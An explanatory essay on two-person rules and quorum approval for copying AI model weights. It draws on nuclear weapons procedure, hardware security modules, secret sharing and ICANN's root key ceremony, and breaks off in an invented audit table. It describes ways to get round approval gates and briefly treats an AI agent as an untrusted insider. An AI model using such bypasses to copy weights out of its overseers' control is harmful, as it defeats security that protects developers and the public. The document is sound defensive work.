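# Two-person rules and multi-party authorization for copying or exporting AI model weights

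## Model weights, who can copy them, and what a second approver is for

A two-person rule for model weights means that nobody can copy an AI model's trained parameters, or take them out of protected storage, alone. A second authorised person has to approve, and the storage system has to block the copy until that person does. Armed forces apply the same idea to nuclear weapons, and organisations that guard important cryptographic keys apply it to the keys. AI developers have reason to use it because model weights are the most expensive thing many of them own, and one person with the right permissions can copy the files in an afternoon.

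### What there is to copy

A large language model has an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, including how many layers the model has and how they connect. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers used in that calculation, and they hold everything the model learned in training. A training run can last months, so engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals in case a machine fails or a change makes the model worse. A developer therefore has to guard the finished model, its checkpoints (the late ones nearly as capable as the final version), variants for particular products, and a working copy on every cluster of servers that answers customers.

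Weight files are large for an office but small for a data centre. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher (shawwn on GitHub), counted 235 gigabytes for all four of the LLaMA language models that Meta trained in 2023, or about two bytes per parameter. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of *Kimi K3* online in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. That is under five bits per parameter. Storing each number with fewer digits, which engineers call quantisation, shrinks the file but loses some quality.

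*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, treats the size of model weights as an advantage for defenders, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a password. This advantage depends on someone watching the network or on an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave. Without either, size delays a thief very little. Presser downloaded all of LLaMA in 98 minutes at about 40 megabytes a second. At that speed, Kimi K3 would take about eleven hours.

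A thief who gets the weights needs little else to use the model. RAND's report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief avoids that expense and doesn't need the data or research behind the model. The thief still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and needs the architecture, which they might infer from the structure of the weights. The largest models require data-centre hardware, but anyone can rent it. Two days after LLaMA leaked, Presser quoted a user who ran the largest of the four models on a single rented chip for $1.50 an hour.

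The developer also cannot take a copy back. When customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can watch for abuse, add safeguards and close accounts. It can do none of this once a copy is on someone else's machine. The LLaMA files appeared in early March 2023 on BitTorrent, a network in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Presser found a working Meta download link among them and published a script that used it. Meta disabled the link about two hours later. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to another host and changed the script to use it, and the downloads continued. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, led GitHub to act against a network of 403 repositories, made up of Presser's repository and copies of it. But those repositories held a script for fetching the weights, and GitHub cannot remove files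 that people pass directly to each other.

All of this applies only to weights the developer has not released. Once a company publishes a model for download, as Moonshot did, guarding its own copies against theft achieves nothing.

### Using, reading and moving

A developer that wants a two-person rule has to split "access to the model" into at least three kinds, because they differ in who needs them and what harm they can do.

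Using a model means sending it text through an interface and getting text back, while the weights stay on the server. Customers and most of the developer's own staff need nothing more. According to RAND, most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to them. Use still carries some risk, since an outsider can train an imitation on a model's answers (distillation) or try to work out its parameters from its outputs (extraction). A second approver does not help against either, because no single query looks like a theft.

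Reading the weights means accessing the raw numbers, and permission to do so is usually called direct weight access. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need it for some experiments, as do some engineers who repair training runs. Software does much of the reading, since every server that runs the model must first load the weights into memory. Outside auditors may also need direct access. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, argue that testing a model only through an interface is too shallow for a good audit, and that studying its internals is almost impossible without gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the model.

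Moving weights means putting a copy somewhere else, such as in a backup, a second data centre, a partner's cloud account or a laptop. The move is an export if the copy leaves the storage and machines that the developer has approved to hold it, whether or not it crosses a border. Export-control law uses the word in a separate sense, though one transfer can be an export in both senses.

On an ordinary networked computer, anyone who can open a file can also send it. Permission to read a file but not move it therefore means something only if the machine or the room enforces the difference. Volkov and colleagues describe two ways to do that in an opinion piece that leaves the costs for later work. One is the secure reading room that intelligence agencies use, where visitors hand over their phones at the door and then work freely inside. The other is a stripped-down laptop with no USB port or printer,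 which shows the researcher a screen and takes keystrokes but offers no fast route out for data. RAND proposes a similar restriction in software, with authorised staff handling weights only through programs built to make copying hard. If a developer enforces such limits, few people can move weights, and a second approver has a manageable number of requests to review. Otherwise, everyone with read access can export the weights, and an approval step for exports covers only those who choose to ask.

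### The terms for shared control

A two-person rule requires two authorised people for an action and prevents either from doing it alone. The second requirement matters more. If company policy tells an engineer to get a colleague's agreement before copying a checkpoint, but her own credentials would let her copy it without that agreement, the policy is a good custom but not a two-person rule.

Multi-party authorization uses software to enforce the same idea. An engineer files a request, and the system releases the files or their decryption key only after one or more other people approve it.

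A quorum rule, written k-of-n, lets any k members of a named group of n give the approval. Under a 2-of-5 rule, work can continue when three of the five are unavailable. The rule must state whether the requester counts towards the two, since this determines whether a request involves two people or three. A larger group makes approvers easier to find, but it also gives a dishonest requester more colleagues to approach.

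Split knowledge applies to secrets rather than actions. It means dividing a secret so that no single holder knows anything useful about it. One way to split a 256-bit key that decrypts the weights is to draw 256 random bits, give those to one holder, and give the other holder the result of combining them with the key bit by bit, using exclusive-or. Each piece alone is indistinguishable from noise, whereas cutting the key down the middle would let each holder know half of it. Combining the two pieces restores the key exactly. The protection ends when the holders combine the pieces on a machine, because whoever controls that machine then has the key.

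Standing access is access that a person holds permanently, without asking for each use. Just-in-time access is granted on request, for a stated purpose, and expires automatically, perhaps after a few hours. An engineer with standing read access still has it while she is on holiday, and so does anyone who has stolen her login. Just-in-time access removes that risk outside the granted period, but it does not necessarily involve a second person, since many systems can grant requests automatically. A manager who approves an engineer's standing access on her first day has not approved the individual copies she makes afterwards.

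### Whom a second approver stops

How much this protects depends on the attacker. Protection is usually rated on RAND's scale of five security levels, each defined by the attacks a system at that level can probably defeat. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and SL5 covers most of the top-priority operations of the few most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first revision of a standard for that level. Multi-party authorization first appears in RAND's benchmarks at SL3, which is also the first level to count employees among the attackers.

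A second approver is most useful in three cases. The first is a dishonest employee acting alone to take the weights. He has to persuade or deceive a colleague, and he has to put a request on record before he gets a copy. The second is an outsider who has tricked an employee out of her credentials. He can file a request in her name but cannot approve it, so he also has to trick an authorized approver. The third is an honest mistake, such as a backup job that points at a storage account outside the company. The approver can catch the mistake if the request shows the destination and the approver checks it.

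A two-person rule does not stop two colluding employees, because it assumes that at most one of the people involved is acting badly. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates, and an intelligence service that can do any of these once can try it on a second employee. The rule also fails against an attacker who controls the approval gate, the system that receives requests, collects approvals and releases the weights or their keys. For example, an administrator who can edit the list of approvers can add a second account of his own and use it to approve his own request. Other attacks bypass the gate entirely. RAND lists several ways to do this, including misconfiguration, weaker alternative ways to log in, and less secure extra copies of the same data. For example, an attacker could copy a forgotten checkpoint from a research server with ordinary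 permissions without needing a second person's approval.

RAND sorts 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories, and a second approver directly addresses perhaps two of them: stolen credentials and the recruitment or coercion of staff. Both matter, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. But the report is clear that strength against one category does not make up for a gap in another, so an excellent approval gate does little for a developer whose servers are poorly patched.

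### Two leaks that began outside the developer

People arguing for tighter control often cite the two best-known leaks of model weights, LLaMA's in March 2023 and Mistral's in January 2024. As far as public accounts show, neither was a theft from the developer's own storage.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whom it approved case by case. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the files. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes a Meta spokesperson who said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and stood by the strategy. In an interview transcript that he posted as shawwn (2023), Presser says the leaked bundle contained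 a download link that Meta had sent to an approved recipient, who had apparently included it by accident. He reasonably inferred that the leaker was not a Meta employee.

A second approver at Meta probably would not have mattered if the job had been to check the same application against the same criteria. Meta had approved the recipient's application, and nothing public suggests that it looked odd. A second approver could have changed the outcome only by asking whether the applicant needed the weights at all. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley raised roughly that question in June 2023, writing for a subcommittee of the U.S. Senate (2023), when they asked Meta whether it had considered offering researchers an interface, or a restricted environment on its own machines, instead of the files. That would have been enough for many applicants but not for some, for the reasons Volkov and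 colleagues give about audits, and an approver would have had to work out which applicants needed the files.

The link also shows how an approval can cover more than the approver intends. Meta approved a person, but the link it issued worked for anyone who had it, including Presser. Checking identity at download would have kept unapproved people from fetching the model directly from Meta's servers, but it would not have stopped the original leak, because the leaker already had the files.

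In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and its test scores drew attention within days. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised, watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had built it on Meta's Llama 2 and distributed it, in Mensch's words, "quite openly". Mensch did not ask for its removal, but left a comment under the files suggesting that the poster might consider attribution. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that the company planned to take them down.

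A second approver at Mistral would almost certainly not have prevented this leak, since the company meant its customers to have the model and seems to have cared little when it spread. A second approver at the customer could have stopped it, if the customer had required one for copying the weights it held. When someone at a developer approves this kind of export, they are in effect vouching for the recipient's staff and storage, usually without having seen either. A watermark can help the developer work out whose copy leaked, but only afterwards.

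## Two-person rules for nuclear weapons and quorum rules for cryptographic keys

Armed forces and the custodians of cryptographic keys have enforced shared control for decades, so a developer that wants it for model weights can borrow methods from either. Nuclear crews mostly rely on two people watching each other work, while key custodians mostly rely on a device or cryptographic scheme that works only when enough people take part.

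### Two people at the weapon

At least two authorised people must be present during any operation with an American nuclear weapon, unless a safety rule for that weapon system allows otherwise. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires both to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised steps in the task. The Department also tells units to use as few people as the work allows.

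The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) specifies who can serve on a two-person team. ("Surety" is the military's word for safety, security and control together.) Each member must be certified as reliable, trained in surety, familiar with the rules for the task, able to notice a wrong act promptly, and designated for that particular job. A trusted colleague who does not understand the procedure does not qualify, because she could watch someone sabotage a component without realising it. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and the guard who controls entry to a restricted area cannot serve as the second person for someone inside it. A visitor who does not qualify needs two escorts.

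The rule applies to places as well as tasks. The Air Force designates areas around weapons and critical components as no-lone zones, where nobody may be alone. It posts the signs only inside the building, presumably to avoid revealing what the building holds. Staff must report a violation whenever someone alone in a zone had the opportunity to tamper, even if that person did nothing. In a team of three or more, one member may go out of sight into a lavatory inside the zone, provided nothing in there gives access to the weapon. The two-person requirement lasts until another authorised team takes over or the crew has secured the weapon.

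Locks enforce the two-person rule when no team is present. The Air Force may store a critical component in a concrete vault where every entrance has either two padlocks, with no individual able to open both, or a single lock that needs two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors report to a remote post that is always staffed.

The procedure for maintenance at a Minuteman III missile launch centre is stricter still. Once all critical components have been removed, one qualified person may watch the door alone, but two combination locks must secure the entrance and nobody may know both combinations. If the person at the door knows one of them, the maintenance crew must also fix a numbered wire seal to the door and check the number with someone off-site, both when they attach the seal and when they break it. The crew receives its seals daily and keeps no spares on site, so anyone who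 secretly broke a seal would have no replacement.

Launching a missile also takes more than one person. Launching from an American silo requires turning two keys at nearly the same time, and President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, an online reference entry, describes the keys as too far apart for one person to reach both. A Minuteman squadron has five launch centres, and a prompt launch normally takes commands from two of them, so one two-person crew cannot do it alone. Warheads usually also have a coded device, such as a permissive action link, that blocks arming until someone enters a code. Codes held elsewhere guard against two dishonest people working together.

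Current policy, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), makes the president the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons, so no second person has to agree to the order. The two-person concept applies to the people who hold the weapons and carry out orders. A developer that copies this system therefore has to decide separately whether its chief executive may order an export of weights without a second person's approval.

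Both members must pass screening under the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program before they join a team. The program covers everyone who handles nuclear weapons, has access to them or controls that access, and the 2024 policy requires continuous evaluation. The Department also bars anyone with Sigma 14 access, a Department of Energy category for information about how someone might defeat the controls on a weapon, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

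Crews may depart from the two-person concept in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. The Air Force does not count war exercises as emergencies, and crews must report any departure afterwards. Some of the Department's rules still apply in an emergency, including the ban on using a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

The Department concedes that these measures do not give absolute assurance. Crews have broken the rules, most famously in 2007, when airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber. Some scholars also argue that adding a second checker can make the first one careless.

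### Two-person integrity for codes and keys

Military communications depend on secret keys, which resemble model weights more closely than warheads do because someone can copy a key and leave the original in place. *Two-Person Integrity*, a training text that appears to come from the U.S. Navy, describes a rule that two authorised people must be constantly present whenever anyone handles this material. Storage containers have two combination locks, and the equipment that uses the keys has two locking devices and a physical barrier. Nobody may hold the combinations or keys to both locks.

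The locks keep one person from reaching the material alone, but they would not stop someone who had properly opened the safe from photographing a key while a colleague was out of the room. Requiring both people to stay with the material guards against this. The U.S. Air Force's instruction for users of such material applies two-person integrity to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them. A person alone with a key generator could make an extra copy when the key is first produced, and later counts of the official copies would not reveal it.

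### Quorum approval in a hardware security module

Organisations that hold valuable keys electronically usually store them in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device. A program sends the HSM data and gets back a signature or a decrypted result, while the key stays inside. An attacker who cannot extract the key may target the device's administrators instead, since one administrator who can create a new user can give that user access. Quorum authentication prevents this by requiring more than one administrator to approve the action.

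AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out HSMs and documents the procedure for one of its older command-line tools. During setup, each administrator registers a public key with the HSM and keeps the matching private key. From then on, an officer who tries to create a user alone gets an error. To do it properly, the officers go through four steps:

1. Officer 1 logs in and asks the HSM for a token, a small file that records who is asking and which class of operation the token covers.
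2. Officer 1 passes the token to colleagues. Each approver signs a digest of it (a short fingerprint of the file) with a private key, working outside the HSM.
3. Officer 1 lists the approvers and their signatures in an approval file and submits it. The HSM matches the signatures to the registered public keys and counts them.
4. Officer 1 carries out one operation, and the token becomes void. The next operation needs a new token and new signatures. Logging out or losing the connection also voids the token.

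In AWS's example, the HSM requires two approvals, and Officer 1's own signature counts as one. An administrator who wants two people besides the requester to approve would have to set the required number to three.

The token is also less specific than an approver might assume. It covers user management in general, so the holder can create a user, delete one, or change someone else's password. Officer 2 may think she is approving the removal of a colleague who has left, but Officer 1 could then use the token to create an account for a friend. Officer 2 has to rely on what he told her, or stay and watch. AWS also displays a countdown for each token that is easy to mistake for an expiry time. An officer can keep using an approved token after the countdown reaches zero, as long as the login session stays open.

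Other products let customers set tighter conditions. The *authorization policy* documentation from Securosys, another HSM maker, describes rules that can require a quorum from each of several groups, such as two people from security and one from research. Rules can also impose a waiting period before approvals take effect, which gives others time to object, and can make approvals expire.

Quorums can protect individual keys as well as the administration of the device. With AWS's newer tool, the customer sets the quorum size when creating or importing a key, and it cannot exceed the number of users who have access to that key. AWS's list of operations that can require a quorum includes signing with the key, sharing it with another user, and wrapping or unwrapping (encrypting or decrypting one key with another), but not ordinary decryption. Going by that list, a developer that encrypted weights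 directly under such a key could not require a quorum each time someone decrypted a file.

Anyone who can change the number of approvers a quorum requires can defeat the quorum, so that number needs protection too. AWS has a separate setting for this, and the HSM allows a change only with at least as many approvers as the setting's current value. In AWS's worked example, creating users already takes two approvals, but changing quorum numbers still takes only one, so a single administrator raises that requirement to two. Anyone who inherits an HSM with a quorum should check how many approvals it takes to change the quorum before relying on it.

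A quorum also needs spare members, because a group that loses too many passwords or people locks itself out. AWS advises customers to have at least two more officers than the quorum requires, which makes 2-of-4 the smallest sensible arrangement.

### Quorums that open a session

According to *Multifactor Quorum Authentication*, from the French company Thales, the company's HSM generates the login secret for a role, such as security officer, and splits it across up to 16 USB keys. To log in, a quorum of holders plug in their keys one at a time to a handheld keypad wired directly to the HSM, which keeps the secret off any computer that might have malware. Each holder can protect their key with a PIN.

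Thales gives 3-of-5 as an example. It advises against requiring every holder, because one absence would then block the role, and against requiring only one, because any holder could then act without oversight.

This quorum opens a role but does not approve each action the role then takes. Thales offers a setting called activation, in which the HSM keeps the quorum's login active and lets applications use the keys with an ordinary password. If the HSM restarts or loses power, the holders have to gather again, unless the customer has allowed automatic reactivation after interruptions of up to two hours. A business that needs thousands of signatures an hour could hardly gather a quorum for each one. But with activation the quorum protects only the start of service, and everything after that depends on the password and the application server.

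According to Thales's documentation, current Luna HSMs reassemble the login secret from its pieces inside the HSM's firmware. In older models, covered by Thales's *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, the keypad reassembles the secret and sends only the complete secret to the HSM. Someone who had tampered with the keypad in the older design could therefore have captured the whole secret, however many people held pieces of it.

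### Shamir's secret sharing, with small numbers

Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* introduced the standard way to split a secret so that any k of n people can restore it. The method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line, because infinitely many lines pass through any one point.

Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme, called the dealer, picks a random slope, say 3, and forms the line

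f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17).

"Mod 17" means the dealer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17, so every result is a whole number from 0 to 16. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The dealer gives each holder one other point on the line: (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). The dealer then destroys the slope and the secret.

The holders of (1, 8) and (2, 11) can calculate the slope, (11 − 8) / (2 − 1) = 3, and subtract it from 8 to get the line's height at zero, which is 5. The holders of (1, 8) and (3, 14) get a slope of 6 / 2 = 3 and the same answer. The first pair can also calculate 2 × 8 − 11 = 5 directly, because for any line, twice the height at one minus the height at two equals the height at zero.

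Someone who holds only the share (1, 8) knows that the secret plus the slope equals 8, modulo 17. If the secret were 5, the slope would be 3. If it were 12, the slope would be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely no matter how much computing power the holder has.

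This depends on two details of the set-up. In ordinary arithmetic with positive whole numbers, the point (1, 8) would reveal that the secret is less than 8. Using remainders removes that clue. The dealer must also allow a slope of 0, because rejecting it as "not random enough" would let the first holder rule out 8 as the secret.

Real systems use a prime larger than the key, or process the key a few bits at a time. For a 3-of-5 scheme, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, since three points determine a parabola. Larger quorums need correspondingly higher powers of x.

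As with any split key, the machine that combines the shares then has the whole secret. In Shamir's scheme, the dealer also knows the secret from the start, and honest holders cannot detect a false share. If the second holder submits 12 instead of the correct 11, the formula gives 4, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that 4 is wrong.

### Rebuilding a key, approving its use, and signing without it

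People often describe three different arrangements as "splitting the key", and they protect against different things.

Rebuilding a key from shares suits backups, because the key stays in pieces for years and a quorum puts it together only after a disaster. Once the key is rebuilt, the quorum no longer controls what happens to it.

With quorum authorisation, as in AWS's procedure, the protected key stays whole inside the HSM, which checks for enough approvals before using it. The approvers never handle key material, so they can work from different cities, and the HSM can require approval for every use. The protection depends on the HSM's firmware and on the settings administrators choose.

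In a threshold signature, the holders produce a signature from their shares without ever bringing the key together. In the small example above, suppose that signing a message means multiplying the secret by 4, modulo 17, so the correct result is 4 × 5 mod 17 = 3. The first holder computes 4 × 8 mod 17 = 15, and the second computes 4 × 11 mod 17 = 10. Anyone can now apply the earlier formula to these results and get (2 × 15 − 10) mod 17 = 3, the correct result, without the secret 5 appearing on any machine during signing.

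The example isn't safe as it stands, because anyone who sees the 15 can divide by 4 and recover the first holder's share. In practical schemes such as FROST, which the Internet Research Task Force published in 2024, each holder adds a random number that hides the share and cancels out of the finished signature. The holders can also generate the shares jointly, so no dealer is needed. The method works well when the operation mostly involves multiplying by the key and adding, as in the Schnorr family of signatures, and is harder to apply to other calculations.

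### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The best-documented civilian quorum protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC lets a computer check signatures on the answers, and the chain of signatures starts from one key, the root key-signing key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of this key in HSMs in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

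The root key signs only other keys. The American company Verisign signs the root zone from day to day with its own keys. About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at which the root key signs Verisign's keys for a coming quarter.

A ceremony administrator reads from a script, and an internal witness records the time of each step and any departure from the script. Two safe controllers each open a different safe, one holding the equipment and the other the credentials. ICANN's staff cannot switch on the HSM without at least three of the seven crypto officers assigned to the site, who are volunteers from the internet's technical community and work for neither ICANN nor Verisign. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a key that decrypts the backup, and any five of them could restore it if ICANN lost its HSMs.

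At the ceremony, each officer unlocks a deposit box inside the credentials safe and takes out a sealed bag with an access card. The group checks the bag's serial number against the record of the last ceremony. The administrator starts a laptop that has no hard disk or battery, and three officers' cards activate the HSM. A Verisign representative reads aloud the fingerprint of the file that holds Verisign's keys, and everyone compares it with the one on the screen. After the HSM signs the keys, the staff shut it down, seal everything into new bags, read out the new serial numbers and lock the safes.

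ICANN streams the ceremony and publishes the video, the annotated script and the logs, so outsiders can check, as far as cameras and logs can show, that the HSM signed only the file Verisign sent. The arrangement also keeps any one group from acting alone. An officer holds the key to a deposit box but not the card inside it, so three dishonest officers would still need to get past ICANN's staff, and dishonest staff would need to get three officers' keys or drill the boxes open.

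In February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, ICANN staff found that a lock on one of the safes had failed. ICANN postponed the ceremony, a locksmith drilled the safe open, and the ceremony took place a few days later. Users noticed nothing, because each ceremony produces signatures well before anyone needs them.

Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling. Several crypto officers mailed their deposit-box keys to ICANN, and a small group of staff ran the April ceremony while the officers watched by video. The HSM signed keys for three quarters at once so that ICANN would not need to gather people again until 2021. This weakened the control, because for that day ICANN's own employees held keys that they normally have to get from outsiders. ICANN announced the change in advance and kept the recording and remote witnesses, which made misuse easier to detect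 but did not prevent it.

### Software signing with several keys

A ceremony with safes and travel suits a key that signs four times a year, but open-source software projects need a simpler process. Many follow The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software updates that assumes some keys will be compromised. Its root file lists the public keys for each role and the number of signatures that role needs. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, set up its root this way in 2021. Five people from several organisations held keys on small hardware tokens, and any three could sign a new version of the file.

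TUF's approach is often called threshold signing, but it differs from the cryptographic threshold signature described above. In TUF, each keyholder makes an ordinary signature with their own complete key, and the user's software counts the signatures. A cryptographic threshold signature is a single signature under a single public key, and a verifier can't tell which holders took part. TUF's files are slightly larger, but they show who signed.

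In TUF, each user's software also counts the signatures, so the count doesn't depend on the signer's equipment. An administrator who controls ICANN's HSM or a CloudHSM cluster might find a way to lower the quorum there. Someone who controls a TUF update server gains nothing by lowering the number in the root file, because users' software rejects a new root file unless enough keys listed in the old file and enough keys listed in the new one have signed it. Three of Sigstore's keyholders could therefore remove a fourth whose token had gone missing, and users' software would accept the change automatically.

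The drawback is that each holder signs alone, often at home, with nobody there to check what the computer sends to the token. ICANN's officers, by contrast, sit in one room and hear the fingerprint read aloud.

### What carries over to weights

The Air Force's definition of a violation is the most useful thing to borrow. A developer that adopted it would count any account able to copy a checkpoint alone as a violation, even if the logs showed that nobody had ever used it that way. Checking for such accounts is also much easier than determining whether anyone has misbehaved.

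The requirement that each person can detect a wrong act also applies to model weights, but most approval software meets it badly. Members of a nuclear team watch the work itself, while an approver who clicks a button sees a description written by the person who wants to do the work. AWS's general-purpose token is an example of how far the description and the work can differ. For weights, the approval should name one checkpoint, one destination and one use, and the storage system should refuse anything else. The request should go to someone who knows enough to ask why a partner needs the full model. The counterpart to the bar on people with Sigma 14 access is to keep the engineers who maintain the approval gate off the list of approvers.

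An inventory that finds the right number of warheads in the right places is strong evidence that nobody has taken one, but an inventory can't detect the copying of a weights file, because copying leaves the original unchanged. Only a record of who read the files, or of how much data left the network, could reveal the theft, and a thief who controls those records can alter them. Military key custodians face the same difficulty, which is a reason to treat two-person integrity as a closer model than the nuclear two-person rule for people who work with raw weights.

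Hardware security modules (HSMs) are less suited to protecting weights than keys. The root key ICANN uses is 2,048 bits long and can stay permanently inside the device, because signing happens there. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 total about twelve trillion bits, and the servers that run the model need them unencrypted in the memory of their accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. An HSM can hold the key that decrypts the weights, and a quorum can control that key. After the HSM releases the key, the weights are in the memory of perhaps hundreds of machines, and their protection depends on who can log in to those machines and what data can leave them.

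In principle, a developer could run a model the way key holders produce a threshold signature, splitting the weights into shares on separate machines so that no machine ever holds them all. The method suits multiplication and addition, which make up most of a language model's arithmetic, but the steps in between require the machines to exchange large amounts of data. In 2023, Ye Dong and colleagues reported in *PUMA* that producing one token this way from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model took about five minutes. Faster protocols have followed, but commercial services produce dozens of tokens a second from much larger models.

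How often approval is needed also matters. ICANN can spend a day on each key ceremony because it needs only four a year, whereas a developer's servers load weights at any hour, whenever a machine restarts or demand rises. Requiring a quorum for each load would either stop the service or train people to approve without looking. Thales's activation setting suggests a workable division in which people approve the machines that may hold the weights, those machines load them without further approval, and the approvers must authorize every copy to anywhere else.

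Key custodians can also recover from a theft by replacing the stolen key, which loses its value once users' software stops trusting it. ICANN replaced the root key in October 2018 and scheduled another replacement for October 2026, and Sigstore's keyholders can retire a stolen key in an afternoon. A developer cannot recover from a theft of model weights this way, because a stolen copy doesn't depend on other people's software trusting it and works just as well after the developer releases a successor.

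## Counting and cutting the people who can reach the weights

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model, so it needs to know beforehand who could take one. Most developers could probably name the people they have authorised to read the weights, but a two-person rule has to constrain everyone who could get the files without anyone else's approval, and those people are harder to list.

Many people can usually reach the weights, because collecting the data and training a large language model takes many teams (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the paper that describes this problem, proposes limiting how many people have unilateral access. A person belongs on the list of those who do if she could get a copy she can read with her current permissions and nobody else's agreement. The U.S. Air Force applies the same standard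 of opportunity to its no-lone zones.

### Finding the copies

Counting the people who can reach the weights starts with finding the copies, because a person's access depends on where they are stored. RAND names five environments where a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, the public service, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model itself. Each one produces copies. Training jobs write checkpoints, researchers leave modified versions on shared drives, and servers keep a copy on local disk to restart faster. Backup software then duplicates any of these files without anyone choosing to copy the weights.

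Asking teams what they hold will miss some copies. A developer can also scan every storage account for very large files, and read the logs of training and conversion jobs to see where those jobs wrote their output. Searching by digital fingerprint finds only exact duplicates, since quantising the weights changes the bytes and therefore the fingerprint.

The resulting register needs a row for each copy, listing its model and training step, location, owner, and, if it is encrypted, who controls the key. Copies that nobody claims are the easiest to delete. If the work has to be done in stages, finished models should come first, because Shah and colleagues consider weights after the last stage of training the most likely immediate target.

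### Finding the readers

The next step for each copy is to expand the storage system's permission list until only names remain. Groups often contain other groups. A service account, which programs use to log in, expands to everyone who can sign in as the account, read its password or edit a program that runs under it. Shah and colleagues suggest treating an AI system as an untrusted insider when designing controls, so an AI agent that can start jobs on the cluster belongs on the list, along with the people who can give it instructions.

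Some permissions can't be expanded into a list of names. RAND cites a 2023 case in which AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. They had published a sharing link that opened far more storage than they intended. As with Meta's LLaMA link, the developer can't count the people who have such a link, so it should revoke the link.

Encryption reduces the number of people who can reach the weights only if different people control the files and the keys. Someone who can read an encrypted checkpoint but cannot use its key gets nothing useful. Administrators who run both the storage and key systems can still decrypt the weights.

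### Finding people who could give themselves access

The official permission list usually omits the people who run the systems underneath it:

- Cluster administrators control the machines that load the weights, and can usually read whatever is in those machines' memory.
- Cloud administrators can often copy a disk or change who may read a storage account.
- Identity administrators manage logins and groups. One of them could join the readers' group, or reset a reader's password and log in as her.
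- Engineers whose code runs inside a job that loads the weights could add a few lines that write the weights somewhere else.
- Staff at cloud and data-centre partners may control the hardware or the software layer beneath the developer's own systems.

The next round of the search has to find everyone who could take over the accounts just found. A help-desk worker who can reset an identity administrator's password can reach the weights in two steps. The count is complete when another round adds no names.

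A developer will rarely get names from its cloud partner, but it can ask how many of the partner's staff could reach its machines and what stops them from doing so. If the partner won't answer, the developer should record the number as unknown rather than zero.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 900 staff and a readers' group of 24 people, which its managers regard as the list of those with weight access. The company and every figure here are invented. An audit follows the steps above, counting each person once, and finds this:

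| Route to a readable copy | People with this route | Not already counted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official readers' group | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Cluster administration | 18 | 14 | 38 |
| Cloud or identity administration | 16 | 9 | 47 |
| Backup system | 10 | 6 | 53 |
| Cloud and data-centre partners | 30 | 30 | 83 |
| Research drive holding an old checkpoint | 85 | 70 | 153 |
| Code that runs in jobs that load weights | 140 | 95 | 248 |

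The effective list of people who can reach the weights has 248 names, about ten times as many as the official list. Halving only the official list would somewhat inconvenience the people who use it and would remove at most 12 of the 248.

Suppose the developer instead deletes the old checkpoint and requires a second person's approval before a job that loads weights can write anywhere new. The list falls to 83 people, and nobody in the readers' group loses access. Deleting the checkpoint alone would remove fewer than 70 people, because some of those researchers also write job code. The developer has to recount after each change, because subtracting a row's count from the total can overstate the reduction.

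### Why the number matters

Suppose each person on the list has a 0.1% chance in a given year of stealing the weights or of losing control of their account to someone who will. If p is that chance and n is the number of people, the chance of at least one such case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 500 people this gives 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, and with 50 people about 5%. A two-person rule that held perfectly would require two such people, so the table below also gives the chance of at least two in the same year. The rows for 24, 83 and 248 people come from the invented developer.

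| People on the list | At least one case | At least two cases |
|---|---|---|
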